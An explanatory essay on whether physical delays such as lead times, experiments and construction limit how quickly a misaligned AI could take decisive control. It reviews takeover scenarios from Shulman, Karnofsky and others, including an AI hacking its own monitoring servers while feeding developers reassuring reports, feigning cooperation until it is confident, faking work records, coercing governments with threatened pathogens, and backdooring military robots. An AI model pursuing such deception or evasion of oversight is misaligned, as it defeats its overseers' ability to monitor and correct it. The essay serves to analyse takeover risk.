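# Do physical delays limit how fast a misaligned AI could take decisive control?

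## What has to happen, and which delays matter

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains power over the world against the wishes of its makers and users. Some researchers expect a takeover, if one comes, to be very quick, because software can think and copy itself in seconds. Material processes are slower. Power stations take years to build, cell cultures take days to grow, and spacecraft take months to reach Mars. A physical delay is the time such a process takes however well someone plans it. The question is whether these delays set a minimum time for a takeover.

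How people should prepare depends on how fast a takeover could happen. If it has to take years, people may have time to notice it and respond, and governments can rely partly on that. If it can take days, almost all of the protection has to be in place before anyone switches the system on.

### Control, extinction and disruption

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, whether or not it is hostile or conscious. Decisive control means power over the world that no remaining person, state or rival AI can reverse. The nearest term in the literature is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages that would let an AI "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Barrett and Baum, 2016, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*). *Scenarios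 and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) sets a stricter standard, requiring the AI to have effective countermeasures against every move its opponents could make. The choice of standard affects timing, because an AI that only has to be stronger than everyone else may need little new equipment, while one that must be able to counter every missile submarine and every saboteur near its power lines probably has a good deal to build first.

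How large an advantage an AI needs also depends on its opponents. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. Both are about states that own AI, but the reasoning also applies to an AI acting for itself when people still have other capable systems on their side.

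Control is a different outcome from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent human disempowerment, and disruption from which people can recover. Decisive control by a misaligned AI would be a form of permanent disempowerment, and people might remain numerous and even prosperous under it. Extinction can also happen without lasting control, for example if an AI killed everyone and then lost its own electricity supply. Even a cyberattack that blacked out a continent for a month would fall short of control if people could restore the grid and shut the attacker down.

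Barrett and Baum treat gaining the advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps. The relevant time is when the AI's control becomes irreversible. That could happen before most people have noticed any harm, and long before the AI has finished whatever it plans to build.

### From fast takeoff to physical limits

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom asked how long the explosion would last. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading guide to his book, summarises his categories: a slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He modelled the rate of improvement as the effort going into the system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard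 it is to make the system smarter. He expected the effort to climb steeply once the AI did most of the work, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The guide's author doubted this argument.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes clear that takeoff in Bostrom's sense refers to growth in capability. An AI could go from human level to far beyond it within a week, while the number of factories, robots and rockets in the world stayed about the same. So a fast takeoff does not by itself imply a fast takeover. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested one link between the two in a comment under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but without such changes he saw little reason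 to think of AI as exceptional.

The objection from physical limits is older than Bostrom's book. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to peptide laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a self-assembling nanodevice by courier. He replied that thinking is only part of science, and that most experiments on living things "take calendar time" however clever the experimenter. His examples were ageing, cancer, nuclear fusion and particle physics. Discovery is slow in all of these areas, but it is much less clear that a takeover requires discoveries in any of them.

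The dispute has since become slightly more specific. The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to produce things like molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two". Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it automated AI research. But it says almost nobody has worked out the other half of the argument, which would mean taking a particular technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimating how long the work would take them.

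The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to be lethal by default, disagrees with Kelly. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* includes the belief that governments would have time to respond in a list of false assumptions. It points out that people are far from the limits of how fast engineering and construction can go, and that algae, in effect solar-powered factories that copy themselves, can double in less than a day. This shows what physics permits, but not how long it would take to get from present industry to factories that copy themselves that quickly. Epoch AI calls biological growth rates weak evidence on their own.

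More calculation could change minds in this debate, because the participants mostly share the relevant values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar split over how powerful AI will be. One camp expects the first owner of superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else, another expects the AI itself to escape control, and a third expects AI to replace much human work without giving anyone a decisive military advantage.

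### Kinds of delay

Takahashi observes that every physical phenomenon has a time constant, which is another name for a physical delay. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

Signal time is how long a message takes to arrive. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to go halfway round the Earth and 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon.

Travel time for people, machines or cargo is hours by aircraft, weeks by container ship, and anything from minutes to years in space.

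Production time is how long it takes to make one item once the materials and tools are ready.

Lead time is the time between ordering something and having it in working use. It includes any queue at the factory, production, shipping, installation and testing.

Doubling time is how long a stock, such as robots or factories, takes to become twice as large. Ten doublings multiply a stock about a thousandfold, so that growth takes ten years if the stock doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month.

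On Earth, signal delays hardly affect how fast an AI could take control. Takahashi argues that the speed of light limits how fast a widely spread AI can respond as a single mind, and that separate copies need time to agree. But these delays are ordinarily fractions of a second, while opposing governments need at least hours to respond.

The time production takes depends on the wait for the first unit and the rate at which later units follow. A car factory may take two years to build and then turn out a car every minute. If a plan needs one device, only the wait for the first unit matters, but if it needs a million, the rate may matter more. This distinction matters in an argument between two readers of KatjaGrace about the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and quickly replacing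 them. The other answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Both took the first bomb for granted and disagreed about how much a handful could achieve, which depends largely on how fast more could follow.

The hard floor of a delay is the part set by physics or chemistry, such as the time a cell takes to divide. The rest comes from custom, regulation and queues. Suppose a buyer waits three years for a transformer that the factory can build in six months. The buyer spends the other two and a half years in a queue, which someone with enough money or influence may be able to skip. Even the six months may not be a hard floor, since a better factory could build the transformer faster.

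A hard floor is also specific to one process. An AI can look for another process that achieves the same outcome with a lower floor, and much of the disagreement between Kelly and MIRI is about how often such a process exists and how long it would take to find.

### The critical path and the limit on acceleration

Many long lead times run side by side, so the total delay is less than their sum. Engineers plan around the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. This chain sets the shortest time in which the whole project can finish.

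Suppose a data centre needs 18 months for the building, 30 for the grid connection and 12 for the chips, all starting at once, followed by 3 months of installation. The project takes 33 months, and getting the chips sooner doesn't shorten it. If the operator halves the wait for the grid connection to 15 months, the total falls by only 12 months, to 21, because the building is now the slowest item. Likewise, a slow step limits a takeover only if it lies on the critical path of the fastest plan available, and removing that step may leave another step as the limit.

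There is a simple bound on how much faster thinking can help. Let a project take a time T, and let f be the share of T that consists of waiting nobody can compress. Thinking, designing and deciding take up the remaining share, 1 − f. If an AI does that part s times faster, the project takes

fT + (1 − f)T / s

and the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s). However large s becomes, this factor never exceeds 1/f. Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it must run in sequence.

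A five-year project with 20% waiting of this kind contains one year of waiting and four years of thinking. If the thinking is ten times faster, the project takes 1.4 years, and if it is a hundred times faster, about 1.04 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the one year of waiting. This minimum depends heavily on f, and if only 2% of the five years is true waiting, it falls to a little over five weeks. Whether physical delays make a quick takeover impossible therefore depends on the size of f and on whether the AI has to carry out that particular project at all.

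A cleverer AI might also spend less time waiting by choosing its experiments better and so needing fewer of them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts a bound on this too. In his model, an agent picks the most productive available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, each test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 1, which never wastes a test, can therefore progress at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however few hypotheses are productive. In his simulations, even the agent with β = 1 needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

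These numbers only illustrate a hard floor, because Luuk fixed the time per test in advance and made it the same for every agent. Nobody knows the right β for human scientists either. If it is about 0.001 rather than 0.1, the ceiling is a thousandfold and hardly constrains anything.

### Which delays limit a takeover

Whether a delay limits how fast a misaligned AI could take decisive control depends on whether the takeover must wait for it, whether the AI can shorten it, and whether the AI can get through it beforehand without anyone noticing.

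Many impressive delays do not matter because the AI does not need the step they slow down. Luuk lists four conditions that must all hold for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks: a very intelligent system must exist, have or quickly gain the knowledge it needs, quickly turn that knowledge into control, and then misuse the control. Slow experiments prevent this only if the AI lacks necessary knowledge that it can get in no other way. They do not slow an AI that already knows enough and can reach dangerous equipment behind a weak authorisation barrier, or one that can win by purely digital means. Similarly, a twenty-year development time for a new weapon would not matter if the weapons already in storage were sufficient.

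Whether an AI can shorten a delay depends on its cause. Money can buy a place further up a queue, and extra robots or workers can speed up construction. Running a hundred experiments side by side shortens a search, but each experiment still takes just as long. When Luuk added ten steps that required official approval to his digital scenario, a highly capable agent went from being 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one to 2.8 times as fast. His agents always waited for permission, however, and a misaligned AI might forge it, at some risk of exposure. Forgery wouldn't shorten the time a cell culture takes to grow.

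Discussions of physical limits most easily overlook the possibility that an AI gets through a delay before it makes any open move. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, as outlined in the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, the AI first prepares covertly, pretending to be cooperative throughout. MIRI likewise expects an AI to give no cause for concern until it is confident of winning. If a plan takes five years and only the last six months look suspicious, people get six months of warning. The AI may not even need to hide anything, since companies may, for their own reasons, openly build the robots, factories and power stations it would need. Waiting is risky for the AI, though, because its makers may retrain or replace it, and a rival system may overtake it.

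Physical delays also slow the people responding to the AI. Takahashi notes that a temporary lead can become decisive if its holder makes enough progress before others catch up, and catching up involves physical delays too. For example, if a government's only effective countermeasure takes two years to prepare, six months of warning helps it little.

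## Routes that use computers, people and weapons that already exist

The strongest reply to the argument from physical delays is that a misaligned AI might not have to build anything. The world already has data centres, armies, missiles, money and billions of people who work for pay. If an AI could take over enough of these, it would not have to wait the years it takes to build a factory or develop a weapon.

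### The case for taking over what exists

AI risk researcher Carl Shulman set out a detailed version of this case in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. It begins with the AI hacking its own servers, which run the software that developers use to train, test and monitor it. An AI that controlled those servers could change how it was trained and monitored while still sending its developers encouraging reports. Shulman thinks people could lose to the AI at this point without knowing it, even though they still controlled every robot and weapon.

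He describes two ways it could continue. The AI may wait while people build chip factories, robots and automated armies with its help, because they believe their systems are safe and fear falling behind rival countries. The takeover then happens when the army disobeys an order. Or the AI may move early, because newer models are about to replace it or because it expects to be found out. It would then favour actions that take a lot of knowledge and little equipment, such as stealing money, hiring people under false pretences, and bargaining with governments or threatening them.

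Shulman expects these actions first because better software improves every existing chip at once, while a better chip design improves only the chips that factories have yet to make. He applies the same reasoning to weapons. Better targeting and analysis of sensor data would make an ally's existing missiles and aircraft more effective, and might reveal where other countries hide their nuclear submarines. He cites as a precedent the two Iraq wars, where he recalls American forces inflicting about 100 losses for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were accurate.

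Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that an AI need not be cleverer than people to take control. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ elementary calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That workforce would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the developer could run it on computers it already had.

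People could still switch the computers off, so in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs acquire an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might operate inside a company's data centre and hide their activity by faking records of useful work. From there they would earn money, recruit more allies, break into other computers and build weapons, until governments hesitated to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

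By July 2025 Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic, and his emphasis had changed. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that the ideal strategy for an AI is in many ways to do nothing. It would behave well, write everyone's code and accept more and more responsibility, until it ran so much of the world that there was no longer a contest for control. He adds that an AI facing replacement would probably spend its time trying to make its successors loyal to it.

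Both men's scenarios involve a lot of construction. People do the building if the AI waits, but an AI that moves early has to use threats and allies to gain time to build robots. Shulman says that threats alone would not be enough to take over everything. Of the ways Karnofsky lists to overpower humanity, only thoroughly infiltrating the world's computers needs no new equipment. The speed of a takeover with today's equipment therefore depends on what an AI could do with hacking, captured weapons, coups and human helpers, all of which have a track record.

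### Malware and faulty updates

Self-copying malware is the fastest of these routes. The Slammer worm spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The worm slowed because its copies clogged the networks, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

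A longer article by the same researchers, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), counts at least 75,000 infected machines and reports cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Within an hour many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic, which relieved the networks, but the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. The owners of these machines had not installed a fix that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

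Slammer contained no instructions to damage or control the machines it reached, so it only caused disruption. Moore and colleagues worried about a quieter successor that would stop spreading after ten minutes and lie dormant for later use. They thought people would need hours or days to identify such a worm and might never find many of the infected machines.

An AI could prepare a takeover that way, but it could not spread itself like Slammer, which fitted into a single 404-byte packet and never had to wait for a reply. The Code Red worm of 2001 was about ten times as large and did have to wait, and the number of computers it infected took 37 minutes to double. A one-terabyte AI model would need more than two hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the receiving computer would have to be able to run it. Shulman discusses an 80-terabyte model, which would fill the memory of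 500 to 1,000 of the leading chips of 2023. So an AI could send small attack programs around the world in minutes, but it could not install itself on most of the computers they reached.

A trusted update can reach more machines than a worm because computers install it automatically. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but over a hundred times the number that the Slammer worm infected.

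The repairs took much longer than the damage, partly because technicians had to fix many machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were back within hours and about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online ten days later. A University of California San Diego study, summarised in This Week Health's *More Than 750 Hospitals Experienced Disruptions At Hands Of Crowdstrike Breach*, found a median outage of about five hours in American hospitals, though some lasted more than two days.

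Nobody was trying to prevent the recovery in either case. An AI that controlled an update channel might install something that worked quietly instead of crashing the machine, and might interfere with repairs. Even so, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he gives cyberattacks a low priority among AI risks. He said that when hackers shut down infrastructure, the staff generally restart it by hand within a few hours, and that Russia's attempts to seriously damage Ukraine with cyberattacks have been underwhelming. He thinks worms can cause random mayhem but are a poor way to achieve anything specific.

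He was talking mostly about people who misuse AI, and his argument is weaker against an AI that already controls the computers its overseers rely on. But the AI controls a hacked machine only until someone disconnects it, wipes it or cuts its power. To have lasting control, the AI would have to stop people from doing that, which it can rarely do with software alone.

### Missiles and automated weapons

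An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may take only 10 to 15. An AI that could launch these missiles could destroy several governments within an hour. But it would not then govern anyone, and it might well lose the power lines and data centres it ran on. It would probably gain more by using the threat of a launch to coerce people, and the pace of its takeover would then depend on how they responded.

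Gaining control of the missiles is the harder part. Armed forces keep their nuclear command systems separate from the internet, and a launch normally requires several people, any of whom may have doubts or refuse. In September 1983, a Soviet computer system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning a false alarm.

The usual reply is that an AI could deceive the people in the chain, or could have tampered with the equipment before anyone isolated it. Shulman makes the second argument about military robots, whose software other AI systems would have designed to be vulnerable "from the bottom up". His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, mentioned a human precedent, a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a programmer could hide a way into it without leaving a trace in its source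 code. Isolating a system does little to protect it from a flaw it had from the start. However, armed forces often take years to replace their software, so an AI might have to wait years before it could use this method to act quickly.

Captured weapons also need crews, including those that can fire automatically. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the Phalanx ship-defence gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems can, under defined conditions, choose and attack targets without a person firing each shot. But a Phalanx gun holds about 1,550 rounds and fires up to 4,500 a minute, so sailors have to reload it after some 20 seconds of continuous fire. Aircraft and missile launchers also depend on ground crews. An AI that seized such weapons today could probably use them for one surprise attack, after which the crews would cut the power or refuse to reload.

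This may change. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the American military as rapidly expanding its use of AI, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers robots that fully replace soldiers. According to the Forethought paper, an AI with strong hacking skills might seize such robots after an army had deployed them. The objection about crews would then fail if robots also did the loading and repairs.

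Faster weapons would not necessarily shorten wars. On 80,000 Hours in 2025, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed the possibility of a "flash war", in which fighting escalates too quickly for people to control. But he expects wars to end for political reasons, after people have suffered and died.

### Coups

Coups are probably the best evidence of how quickly a small group can take over a state with forces that already exist. Tom Davidson explains in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that in a military coup, some members of the armed forces direct them to seize power. The planning may take months, but the open phase is usually short. In Chile, it lasted from early morning to mid-afternoon on 11 September 1973. The attempt to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, after commanders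 declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne catalogued 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010. About half succeeded, which they define as the plotters holding power for at least seven days. That definition is sensible for studying coups, but holding power for a week falls far short of control that nobody can reverse. Myanmar's army took over the government in one morning in February 2021 and was still fighting for much of the country years later.

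Coups can be this quick because the plotters don't have to defeat the rest of the army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Naunihal Singh, who studied coup attempts in Ghana, explains this as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to make everyone believe that they have already won, often by seizing a broadcasting station. Opponents can stop a coup in the same way. In Spain in February 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in the middle of the night to oppose a coup, and it was over by midday.

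An AI would find it harder than a general to get officers to support a coup. Officers support a general partly because they expect to keep their jobs and their lives under the new ruler. They have less reason to expect this under an AI, and an openly declared AI coup might unite factions that would otherwise have stayed neutral.

An AI might avoid the difficulty by staying hidden. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* assumes that an AI would keep its takeover secret and rule through human puppets. Forethought's report is mainly about human plotters, but it adds that they might unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI, which would let their coup succeed and later seize power itself. An AI that controlled an army's communications could also feed officers false news about who was winning. Expectations about who will win can shift within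 hours, so none of these methods necessarily takes long.

The bigger limit is that a coup gives an AI control of only one country. According to the essay on robotic infrastructure, differences between systems of government make it hard to take several countries at once, and a pause after the first would give other AIs time to take the rest. The AI's country would also, according to the essay, be most vulnerable to outside attack while its robots are being built. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country that leads AI development could ultimately extend to the whole world. But the country would first have to become far more powerful than all the others, and much of that power would presumably have to be built.

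### Paying, persuading and threatening people

An AI without a body could pay people to act for it. Moving money takes minutes, and Shulman cites North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts as a modest example of what hackers can already raise. He concedes that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build the army of a major state. But an AI could use that money to hire many people to rent buildings and move equipment, probably without their knowing who employed them. Each job would take days or weeks, as it would for any other employer.

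Shulman also suggests that an AI might bargain with governments, offering advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in exchange for server farms and workers to build robots. Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replies that each government would worry that another would accept first, and that the AI might be a better negotiator than any human.

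His model is the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a small force with better weapons gathered local allies, who did most of the fighting and later lost their own independence. The conquest took a little over two years, from Hernán Cortés's landing in April 1519 to the fall of the Aztec capital in August 1521, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. Patel added the example of the East India Company, which took about sixty years after its victory at Plassey in 1757 to become the dominant power in India.

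Slow ships and marching armies explain part of these times, and an AI would not face either delay. The rest was spent on negotiation, mistrust and changes of side, which are much harder to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that technology may accelerate while human thought and institutional schedules do not. In its example, the Cuban missile crisis runs ten times as fast, lasting 31 hours and giving President Kennedy 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. An AI that needs a government's agreement has to wait for ministers to meet and argue. It could give them a deadline, but frightened people with little time to think may be as likely to attack as to give in.

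Persuading large numbers of strangers looks even less promising. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that political campaigns spend huge sums and change very few votes, and he sees little sign that adding clever persuaders would help. He worries more about people becoming loyal to an AI companion, but these relationships take time to form.

Threats can work faster. Shulman argues that an AI able to kill most of the world's people with a biological weapon would have the bargaining position of a nuclear power, and that governments might not dare to destroy its servers. He also mentions threats against individual leaders, whose movements an AI could learn by hacking. Such threats might restrain a government within hours.

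If the AI carried out a threat to release a pathogen, the disease would take weeks or months to spread widely, judging by past pandemics. The new influenza of 2009 had reached 74 countries about eight weeks after doctors identified it, and Covid-19 had reached 114 countries about ten weeks after China first reported cases. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people over roughly a year, and most states kept functioning. Karnofsky considers a pandemic one of the worst strategies for an AI, because it would enrage and alert everyone without putting the AI in charge of anything.

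Shulman also treats the threat as an intermediate step. In his scenario, a frightened government leaves the AI alone while the AI builds up robots that can survive without people. Even if the threat works quickly, this build-up is slow, and the threat has to stay credible throughout it to every government that might act.

### From a strike to control

An AI with the right access could strike within minutes. To take decisive control that quickly, it would also have to stop everyone who could cut its power, retake its weapons or build a rival system.

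Suppose a misaligned AI had to disable the forces of all nine nuclear-armed states in the same hour, and had a 90% chance of success against each. If the nine outcomes were independent, its chance of succeeding against all of them would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If all nine forces depended on the same faulty software, one flaw might let the AI disable them all, and its chance would be close to 90%. A weakness shared by its opponents would help the AI more than extra speed.

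A failed attempt would also reveal what the AI wanted. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI with a 39% chance of success would have good reason to wait for better odds, but waiting would again put it at risk of being replaced or discovered.

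Once the main armies had surrendered, the AI would still have to control the population. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong outlasted much better-armed American forces. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, and failed only to suppress scattered violence within legal and ethical limits. An AI might ignore those limits, and it could watch people through the cameras and microphones in billions of existing smartphones.

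The phones already exist, and software could do the monitoring. But acting on the results would take force in every town, and that part of Shulman's answer needs new hardware. He mentions an idea from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which each person carries a device that an AI can use to kill them. The world makes roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year. At that rate, it would take almost seven years to make one device for each of about eight billion people. An AI could start with soldiers and officials in far less time, but most people would be outside the system for years.

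Karnofsky's recent view also counts against a takeover that relies only on existing equipment. He told 80,000 Hours that in a conflict with AIs, people would start with most of the resources and would be defending their own ground. Historically, attackers have overcome both disadvantages with better technology, and he has not thought of many other ways AIs could win. He makes a partial exception if almost all AIs turn against people together, which he thinks would leave humanity in deep trouble, especially if the AIs were far more capable than people. Defenders would lose many of the tools they meant to respond with if those AIs turned against them.

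The argument that an AI could take decisive control within minutes is most convincing in Shulman's scenario of a patient AI, where people have already automated their armies and factories.

Shulman also describes a more violent possibility, in which an AI starts a war that destroys both sides except for a few copies of itself, with enough equipment to rebuild industry from nothing. Fear of retaliation might not deter the AI, since training constantly creates and deletes copies of AI systems, and their goals may not include the survival of any particular copy. He calls the equipment a "very extreme technological demand". With present technology it would have to be very large, so a compact version would have to be invented first.

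## How far experiments slow the invention of new weapons and machines

Some takeover plans depend on equipment that nobody has invented yet. Inventing it would take thought, which an AI could do very fast, and tests, which might be much slower. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Thinking a thousand times faster would have saved at most two days on the design. It is harder to estimate how much of the other eleven months would have an equivalent in weapons research, and how much of that an AI could cut.

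### Why inventors have to wait

A chemist has to make a new material before measuring its strength, and a biologist has to wait for cells to divide. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, says it typically takes days to weeks to make the molecule for a new medicine, weeks to months to check whether it is toxic, and years to test it on patients. Researchers often need the result of one experiment to choose the next, so they cannot run the two at the same time.

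Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks human-level AI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks. But he expects laboratories, test ranges and factories to become the scarce inputs once intelligence is plentiful. His example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter aircraft. Engineers learned from pilots already flying early versions that the aircraft had poor range and performed badly at altitude. They then fitted a different engine, which greatly improved it.

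### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, listed five things that hold back even a very intelligent system. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells, hardware and people take time to respond. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and concern for people's safety rule out some actions. The laws of physics set absolute limits, for example on the speed of signals. Amodei expects such a system to find ways around most of these limits eventually, but not around the laws of physics.

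Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He estimates that about one big discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and he thinks cleverer researchers could make such discoveries much sooner. For instance, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

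Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because many discoveries don't depend on one another, but he is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one. He argues that experiments and new instruments need a minimum number of rounds, however clever the experimenter is. The 1/f bound would allow Amodei's tenfold acceleration if a tenth of today's research time is waiting that nobody can shorten, but he reached the figure by judgement and did not measure that share. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about AI's dangers, repeats his definition of powerful AI unchanged.

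Amodei's forecast is for medicine, and some of medicine's delays would not apply to a weapon. He attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, since only a very large trial can detect a small benefit. A weapon with a large effect needs no such trial, and a misaligned AI might ignore the laws and safety rules on his list. But an AI that has to hide cannot openly use the world's laboratories, as the AIs in his forecast can. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace* grants that there may be hard limits, but finds it unclear how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

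The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, predicts that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". Slides by Narayanan divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing methods, turning them into products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

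The two have since clarified their position in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They do not expect AI's capabilities to stall, but they think many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think the limits should lie there, and call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. Some of the delay they describe will therefore exist only if people choose to keep it.

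Much of their argument is about whether customers will adopt new technology. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology because institutions are hard to reform. A misaligned AI does not need to reform an industry if one working device is enough. The need to learn by doing is more relevant to a takeover, because an AI with little experience of physical machinery may have to practise with it, as everyone else does.

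### A simulated search

Luuk uses simulations to quantify the wait for experiments. An agent has 100 hypotheses to test, each of which may improve its score. Whether a hypothesis helps depends on which of several others the agent has accepted, and the agent can test some only after confirming their prerequisites. Luuk then adds "noise", hypotheses that never help. The agent tests one hypothesis at a time, and a failed test takes as long as a successful one. Luuk records how long the agent takes to make every improvement it can find.

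The chance of deliberately picking the best available hypothesis, β, is 0.1 for the ordinary agent and 0.9 for the superintelligent one. Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence, or 3,000 runs in all. These are the mean times in the four scenarios without approval steps:

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no noise | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
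| 70% known at the start, 75% noise | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| 10% known at the start, 90% noise, each test takes 1 unit | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| 10% known at the start, 90% noise, each test takes 100 units | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

When the search is easy, superintelligence speeds it up only 1.8 times, from 22 steps to 12, because even the ordinary agent wastes little time. Adding 300 useless hypotheses to the original 100 raises the advantage to 7.5 times, almost entirely because the ordinary agent now takes 98 steps, while the superintelligent agent takes 13. Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeover through new physical inventions, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and hard searches in the physical world usually involve slow tests.

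In the last scenario, 979 units amount to about ten tests. The superintelligent agent would finish in ten days if each test took a day, or in about two and a half years if each took three months. These test times are assumptions, and the simulation provides no evidence for one over the other. The agent also has to find every available improvement, whereas an AI looking for a weapon can stop at the first one that works. Luuk acknowledges that the superintelligent agent's lead would look larger if the simulation stopped earlier.

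The result also depends on the agents testing one hypothesis at a time. If they could test every available hypothesis at once, the longest chain of prerequisites would determine the total time, and that chain might be three or four tests instead of ten. The superintelligent agent would also lose much of its advantage, because the ordinary agent would no longer lose time on noise. Luuk replies that parallel testing produces more results without making any one test faster, and that it requires more equipment and permission. Both points are fair, but neither shows how long the chain would be in a real project.

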